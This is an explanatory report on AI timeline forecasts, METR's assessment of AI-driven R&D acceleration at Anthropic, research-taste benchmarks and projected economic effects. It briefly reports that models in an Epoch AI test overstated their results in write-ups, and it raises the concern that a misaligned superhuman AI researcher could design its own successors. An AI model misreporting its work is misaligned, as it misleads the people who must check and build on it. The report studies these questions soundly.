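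5. More efficient software and more computing power for training raise effective compute, which determines how much coding the next AI can do and how good its research taste is.

The simulation uses forecasts in which computing power and research staff grow more slowly over time, instead of calculating that growth within its feedback loop. In most runs, better software contributes more to progress toward AGI than additional chips do. Since August 2026 the simulation has also included the training of each new model, because a company can't use a better algorithm until it has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project found that this change made takeoff somewhat slower.

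The first stage of the simulation ends with the Automated Coder, and the second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. The length of the second stage depends on how good AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much research gains from faster coding when experiments still have to wait for chips. In the third stage, AI does all the research. Extra coding ability matters less and less, so the speed of progress depends mainly on research taste and the supply of chips.

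The forecasters ask whether better taste alone, with no extra chips or coding, could sustain an acceleration, which they call a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's estimates in the December version, the median result was no such singularity, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last. But according to the AI Futures Project, each doubling came faster than the last in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the doublings shortened at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*. Growth in computing power can also keep a takeoff going after taste alone is no longer enough.

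This is why the model's results for takeoff vary so widely. In December, it gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 43% within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds chips or expands the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo said he did not trust the model very much on the date of the Automated Coder, and trusted it even less on takeoff, but that he trusted no other single method more.

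### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model needs a threshold for how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. Until August 2026, the forecasters based this threshold on METR's time horizons. They chose a task length that an Automated Coder should manage with 80% reliability and calculated how much effective compute it would take to reach it. Kokotajlo chose one year of human work (2,000 hours). Starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, a steady four-month doubling time would reach that length in June 2029. The forecasters expect an earlier date because they think doublings get easier as tasks get longer. But nobody knows which task length is right, or whether any finite length would be enough.

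The method they now prefer uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's coding. They extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing. In the simplest version, this quantity doubles at fixed intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* were an uplift of 2x at present, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

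months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21

Counting from mid-August 2026, uplift reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November, 17x in April 2028 and 20x in May. Other inputs give other dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
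| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is the least certain of these inputs. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. If employees exaggerate by the same factor every year, this distorts the estimated trend less than the level, but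 nobody has checked whether the factor is constant.

The starting level affects the forecast date partly because it is evidence about the trend. In the table, starting at 4x instead of 2x brings the Automated Coder only eight months closer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the 4x figure, but would move its median for an Automated Coder from about four years away to about 1.3 if the figure were true. This shift is larger because a true 4x would mean that AI had been getting more useful to employees much faster than the author believed, so the doubling time would have to change too.

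The third method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship to guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. If that were a hundred times today's revenue, a company would reach it in two years by growing tenfold a year, or in about two years and seven months by growing sixfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

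The full model combines the three methods, with most weight on uplift, and lets progress accelerate as AI does more of the work. After their own adjustments, the forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
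| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he guessed the inputs to all three and the same simulation turned them into dates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views. They tried to choose inputs before seeing the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his own inputs for it.

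### Why the dates moved

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder | first publication |
| December 2025 | late 2029, Automated Coder | 2032, Automated Coder | corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028, Automated Coder | mid-2030, Automated Coder | faster progress in coding |
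| August 2026 | November 2027, Automated Coder | January 2030, Automated Coder | uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

The superhuman coder milestone from April 2025 was somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. It required an AI to match an AI company with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best coder and 30 times faster.

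The forecasts published in December 2025 gave later dates mostly because of corrections to the earlier model. With Lifland's median estimates, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of these five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever, although ideas were getting harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, the computing power needed for experiments added another, and revised estimates of AI's progress on long tasks accounted for the rest.

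The old model's median was December 2028 when the uncertainty in its inputs was included, but Lifland's own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. It did, and he still moves the new model's dates later for the same reason, though by less.

In April 2026, by contrast, new evidence supported earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) incorporated METR's revised task suite and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Over nine doublings, Kokotajlo's change brings the forecast forward by more than a year. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length an Automated Coder must manage from three years to one, which brings the forecast forward by about another six months at four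 months per doubling. Unlike the new doubling time, which came directly from measurements, the new task length was his judgement about what the measurements meant.

The August revision was smaller and mainly changed the method. Kokotajlo also made a rough check by comparing actual events with *AI 2027*. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

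### The revision of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This was the group's largest revision toward earlier dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved even more, since his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

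The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, together with its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect, because progress also depends on chips, and that wouldn't add any. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a reconstruction of *AI 2027* doesn't reach that pace until about April 2027, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

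The forecasters had not expected this. Even with Kokotajlo's estimates, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. They therefore tried several methods of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| keep only the simulations in which AI has raised the pace to 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |
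| extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | late 2027 |
| extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |

The first method gives the earliest date and is the hardest to trust. It discards the great majority of the simulations, and in a typical remaining one, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The 1.7x estimate had less than a 4% chance under the model. Progress may be unusually fast, but the model may also be wrong or the estimate too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

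The simpler extrapolations do not depend on the full model, and most of them still give 2027. But they depend heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so a mistake about that company could affect nearly all of them. Only the first allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so some of the others' dates may be too late.

In April 2025, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the event, although they mostly expected it later. In November 2026, they thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027. The second claim is much stronger, although the same year would appear in a headline about either.

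### Dates for TED-AI and superintelligence

Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, again if nobody slows development. The range covers their individual estimates, so at least one of them thinks it will more likely than not arrive within fourteen months. In August, a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone less than two and a half years away, or no later than early 2029.

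Fewer dates have been published for superintelligence. According to The Independent, the December 2025 model put it in 2034. For the November revision, the group also used a small model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can sustain an explosion by improving software on a fixed supply of chips. The theory does not settle whether AI can do this, so the prediction describes what would follow from an explosion and is not evidence that one will occur.

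### Criticisms of the models

The blogger titotal, who also found the error in LEAP's vote shares, criticised the shape of the growth curve in the model behind *AI 2027*. The model allows for time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. Ten doublings then take 33 months, twenty take 44, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. If the required task length were a thousand times longer than a forecaster assumed, and so took twenty doublings to reach instead of ten, the date would move by only eleven months. If every doubling took five months, the same mistake would move it by more than four years. The date therefore depends far more on the assumed 10% than on anything METR has measured.

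One of the model's authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms. The group still prefers the steeper curve because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, at which point the horizon must be infinite. This is a good argument that the curve bends upward at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun. The choice of curve made a large difference in December 2025. Switching to an ordinary exponential, with Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, moved his date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the exponential gave 2030. The move to uplift in August was partly a response to this problem, because uplift has a finite target and the shape of its curve matters much less.

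Measuring uplift also addresses part of Naam's objection that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. A well-measured uplift figure would already include the time people lose to agents' mistakes and unclear instructions. But most of the available figures are employees' estimates of their own uplift.

A more basic criticism is that the forecasters, by their own account, have data for only some of their inputs and guess the rest. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same simulation and had seen most of the same evidence, but their medians were more than two years apart and their 90% dates forty years apart. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had not converged as the date approached, one of the forecasters replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". The forecasters respond to the general criticism by saying that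 people who forecast by intuition also guess, but don't write their guesses down. Anyone can change the values on the model's website and see the effect, which makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

They also correct for what the simulation leaves out. Halstead thought the simulation was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, so he lowered these figures to 60% and 80%. In a quarter of his simulations, he required the takeoff to last at least six months, in case real research involves steps that nobody had thought to include. Until August, for example, the model let a company benefit from new algorithms without spending any time on training.

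Another weakness of the November revision is that outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A public graph supports the estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast, but there is much less public evidence that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. If AI accounted for only half, the 1.7x figure would fall to 1.45x, and the forecasters would have kept the wrong simulations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely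 that any such error would overturn the main conclusion.

### A slower model

Epoch AI's GATE model starts by estimating how much computing power a human-level AI would need, based on a comparison with the human brain, rather than extrapolating from what AI can do now. It then divides research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. In the model, software improves faster as AI takes over tasks. With its median inputs, GATE projects AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

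A date from GATE doesn't depend on METR's tasks or on what Anthropic's employees say about their productivity. But estimates of the computing power that a brain needs vary enormously, and the success of present models is more direct evidence than a comparison with biology. New inputs could also change GATE's date, as they did for an older model of the same kind, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. It originally gave 2040 for AGI, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With updated figures, it gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

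### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction and said explicitly that it was not a recommendation. The group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. AI development pauses at about the level of top human experts, and people use that AI for work such as curing diseases. That work begins to bring large benefits in the late 2030s.

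The group thinks the delay is necessary because companies don't yet know how to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably pursue the goals they intend. A system that pursued other goals would be designing its own successors. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. They want the whole industry to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards.

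Governments could slow development by limiting the computing power companies may use for it. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates training runs partly to help the group estimate the effect of such limits, which would depend on whether research taste alone can sustain an acceleration. Where it cannot, which was the median case in December 2025, progress would slow down if the supply of chips were fixed. In the 38% of simulations where it can, progress would continue to accelerate on the chips companies already had, so governments would have to restrict the research itself.

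The same forecasters can expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and recommend a plan that reaches superintelligence in 2040 without contradicting themselves, because the 2027 forecast assumes that nobody intervenes. If governments adopted the plan, the absence of superintelligence in 2030 would not show that the 2027 forecast had been wrong.

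## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on a measurement that METR made inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Developer trials, tests of research skill and company records provide other evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because the studies measure different things: how fast people write code, how much research they get done, or how quickly a company's models improve. A very large gain in coding speed can accompany only a modest gain in the pace of model improvement.

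### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and records of training computation, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

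METR's main estimate compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, as measured by the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). They improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

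METR's overall judgement allows a slightly wider range than the interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. One reason for caution is that the AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced fastest. Another is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before the change and 19 after it, the measured acceleration would be 1.9-fold. If Anthropic would normally have gained 13 points a year in the earlier period, the real acceleration would be only about 1.5-fold.

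The released models alone may not show the change. Mowshowitz notes that their scores are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Anthropic also had stronger, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of the acceleration of 1.7x, which rose to 1.9x when the newest models were added. The AI Futures Project's figure is also 1.7x, but it counts only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

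### Attributing the acceleration to AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI research assistants, such as faster growth in computing power, more hiring or a better training method. METR examined the company's records and is confident that training computation had not started to grow faster. Growth in computation still contributed to progress, but because it continued at its earlier rate, it cannot explain why the pace of progress doubled.

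The other possibilities are harder to exclude. Epoch AI found faster progress on public measures in April and attributed the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps. People can invent a method like that without AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stresses how uncertain this is. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that works without AI, so it relied on indirect evidence such as interviews and internal surveys.

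Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that work done by AI alone would soon matter more. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI helps. He said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

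METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the computing power available for training and experiments that might stop progress within the next twelve months, and found no evidence of a significant one. However, its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on the removed material. The conclusions did depend on it. McCandlish said the redactions were made because the details were commercially sensitive and because explaining what was driving the acceleration could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

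The second reason is plausible, because a competitor could copy whichever uses of AI had helped most. But METR acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers disagreed about the evidence, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

METR's independence and its past expectations make the result more credible. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress. But METR also compared its data with the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the public version "overall understates"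 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company trying to impress investors would more likely have overstated it.

### Trials of developer speed

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from other causes, and METR ran one in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

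The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because the models are much better and people have learned to use them. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own speed. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

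METR could not repeat the trial properly with newer models because, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026), developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. This reluctance creates a selection problem for any such trial. For example, AI might halve the time a developer needs for five of her ten tasks and not affect the other five. If she keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, METR will measure no benefit. Her refusal is limited evidence that AI helps her, because the developers in 2025 also liked tools that slowed them down.

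### What Anthropic reports about itself

METR's subjects in 2025 misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.5, and staff surveys at AI companies may contain similar errors. In informal polls in October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

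In May, METR objected to the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for reasons including its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. Redwood Research questioned a different survey, in which staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and asked Anthropic to disclose what the question was and how long people had spent on it. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment written that spring before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated a much lower speed-up in research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic, of about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x a few months later.

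Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI R&D work AI does, using an R&D Automation Index with six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area measured. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

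These shares show that researchers are handing over longer pieces of work, but they do not measure how much faster the research goes. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks and those tasks took little time anyway, the company gains little. The share of code written by AI has the same limitation. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). However, the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

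### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for other work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 5.5 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take five days, so it would be only twice as fast.

A company in this position would finish 1.8 times as many projects and write 1.8 times as much code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Doing the old projects faster cannot explain all of this increase, so engineers must also be using more code in each project, or writing code that is longer or less useful than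 before.

Kwa estimated how much more research an eightfold increase in code would produce. He assumed that coding had been half of a researcher's work, that AI did not help with the other half, and that research output is the square root of code output times the square root of other work. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

This model assumes that researchers can replace some of their other work with code, for instance by running another experiment instead of thinking harder about the last one. Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily they can do this, staying between 2.75x and 2.9x over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend much more of their time coding, so a fairly modest gain in coding speed is enough to explain an eightfold increase in output. If it is a poor substitute, they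 will spend less time coding, and only a very large gain in speed can explain the increase, but that gain also frees time for other work.

The quality of the code matters more. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, the true increase is 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives about 2x. Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Some researchers may spend more time coding because AI has made it fun. Separate METR research, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that project maintainers would reject about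 half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark.

With these problems in mind, Kwa estimated the increase in a researcher's output at about 2.5x, although some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. He thought the figure could be higher because AI probably helps with work other than coding.

The company's progress rises by less than its researchers' output, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making researchers 2.8 times as productive then multiplies the pace by 1.77. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase in productivity.

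The formula can also be used to calculate productivity from pace. For AI to have raised Anthropic's pace by 1.7 times, as the AI Futures Project estimates, researchers would have to be 2.6 times as productive. This is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times for a few months earlier, although he started from lines of code and METR from benchmark scores. A true twelvefold gain in productivity would raise the pace 3.9 times, which is above the range METR considers plausible.

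| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12x | October 2026 | staff members' estimates of their own productivity |
| 8x | April to June 2026 | code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| about 2.5x | April to June 2026 | a researcher's output, estimated from the code |
| 1.9x | since October 2025 | Anthropic's pace of progress on the AECI, from all causes |
| 1.7x | autumn 2026 | the pace of progress if only AI's contribution had changed |

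In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has now passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that its own safety policy sets.

### Choosing experiments

If AI could take over some of the thinking, the half of the work that Kwa's calculation leaves unchanged would also speed up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of that thinking, the ability to design experiments and learn from them. Its eight research problems cover subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so a model gains nothing from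 being a better programmer. Each run ends after 40 hours of use of a single high-end chip or after 120 hours have passed, whichever comes first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem under the same conditions, without using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made it needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.4. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

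The comparison on each problem is with the best of about three experts, rather than the best of all 24. The experts also had clear goals and quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

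Models also did less than the strongest experts to check whether an improvement was just luck, a weakness that would matter more in real research. The experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The experts also invented nothing in the time available, and 72% of their submissions combined known techniques. TasteVal therefore cannot show whether people are more inventive than models.

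Even so, choosing known techniques efficiently could speed up a company considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in frontier research improves as fast as judgement on their eight problems.

### Inventing methods and answering open questions

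Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their results are harder to interpret because these models already knew of the human method.

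Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents handled all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

One training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than the ones in these tests. Still, the failures fit Anthropic's description in *When AI builds itself*, which says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. Exaggerated write-ups make this weakness a bigger problem, because a person has to check the work before building on it.

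These results are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. A company can make rapid progress through thousands of small improvements that it already knows how to look for, and AI is evidently good at finding those. The acceleration might fade once the easy improvements run out, unless AI can come up with new ideas by then.

### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, two months before METR reported. He argued that no acceleration was visible, that AI had automated only short stretches of research, that returns to research diminish, and that resources such as chips limit how fast research can go.

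METR's report weakens the first point most. The internal models show an acceleration, at least on tasks that computers can check, though someone looking at public models in September could reasonably have seen none. The finding covers only Anthropic. Google DeepMind's survey of its senior staff found no acceleration, but with only twelve respondents it could easily have missed one. Anthropic's pace may still be rising, since the successive estimates were 1.7x and 1.9x, but the difference between them is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

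METR's interviews support Naam's second point, since AI still works mostly as an assistant. But the point proves less than he wanted, because a company can double its pace without AI that can work alone for months if thousands of short tasks that used to fill researchers' days now take minutes.

Diminishing returns are harder to judge. METR saw no sign that they were strong, and progress would not have sped up if they had been severe enough to cancel the benefit of AI. But METR's main figure measures how fast the models improve, not how much effort each improvement takes. Anthropic could double its pace even if every point on the index took more research than the last, as long as AI added research effort even faster. Garicano and Imas found this pattern in AI progress generally, and it would eventually slow a company that could not keep adding effort.

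Resource limits remain Naam's strongest point. METR found none that would take effect within a year, but it had little confidence in that finding, and the supporting analysis is not public. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout the period METR studied, so its record cannot show whether AI would keep accelerating research on a fixed supply of chips, as a software-only explosion requires.

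## Projected effects on work, the economy and the physical world to 2045

Faster AI research at one company has little effect on anyone else until people use the resulting models. The effects then depend on wages, laws, habits and factories as well as on AI. Most economists expect economic growth to stay close to its recent pace and foresee large changes only if AI progresses rapidly, while some researchers think growth could be faster than ever before.

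### How much experts expect AI to matter by 2040

The LEAP panel compares AI with earlier technologies on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Credit cards count as a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity as one of the century (level 8), agriculture as one of the millennium (level 9) and the rise of humans as one of the epoch (level 10). In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of the panel, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, for a total chance of 70% that AI would matter at least as much as electricity. The superforecasters' averages were nearly the same.

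In the summer of 2025, the experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or higher and a 32% chance of level 9 or higher. The chance of level 9 or higher is now 35%, so more than half of the added probability went to level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level. The scale is also hard to apply to a fixed date. Agriculture took thousands of years to have its full effect, and panelists may disagree about what a comparable effect by 2040 would look like.

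The panel's narrower forecasts are easier to check. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the first surveys expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The share of adults who use AI daily for company or emotional support would rise from 6% to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* puts the 2030 figure at roughly seven times the level when the panel answered.

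The forecast rise in the AI-assisted share of work hours, from 4% to 18% over six years, implies a modest gain in output. If people produce 25% more in an hour when AI helps them, output per hour would rise by about 3.5% over the period, or 0.6% a year. A much larger gain would have to come from AI that does whole jobs alone, which would not count as assisted work.

Experts also expected robotaxis to account for 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 8%. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of the panel's forecasters compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Even if the cars drive well enough, their operators still have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

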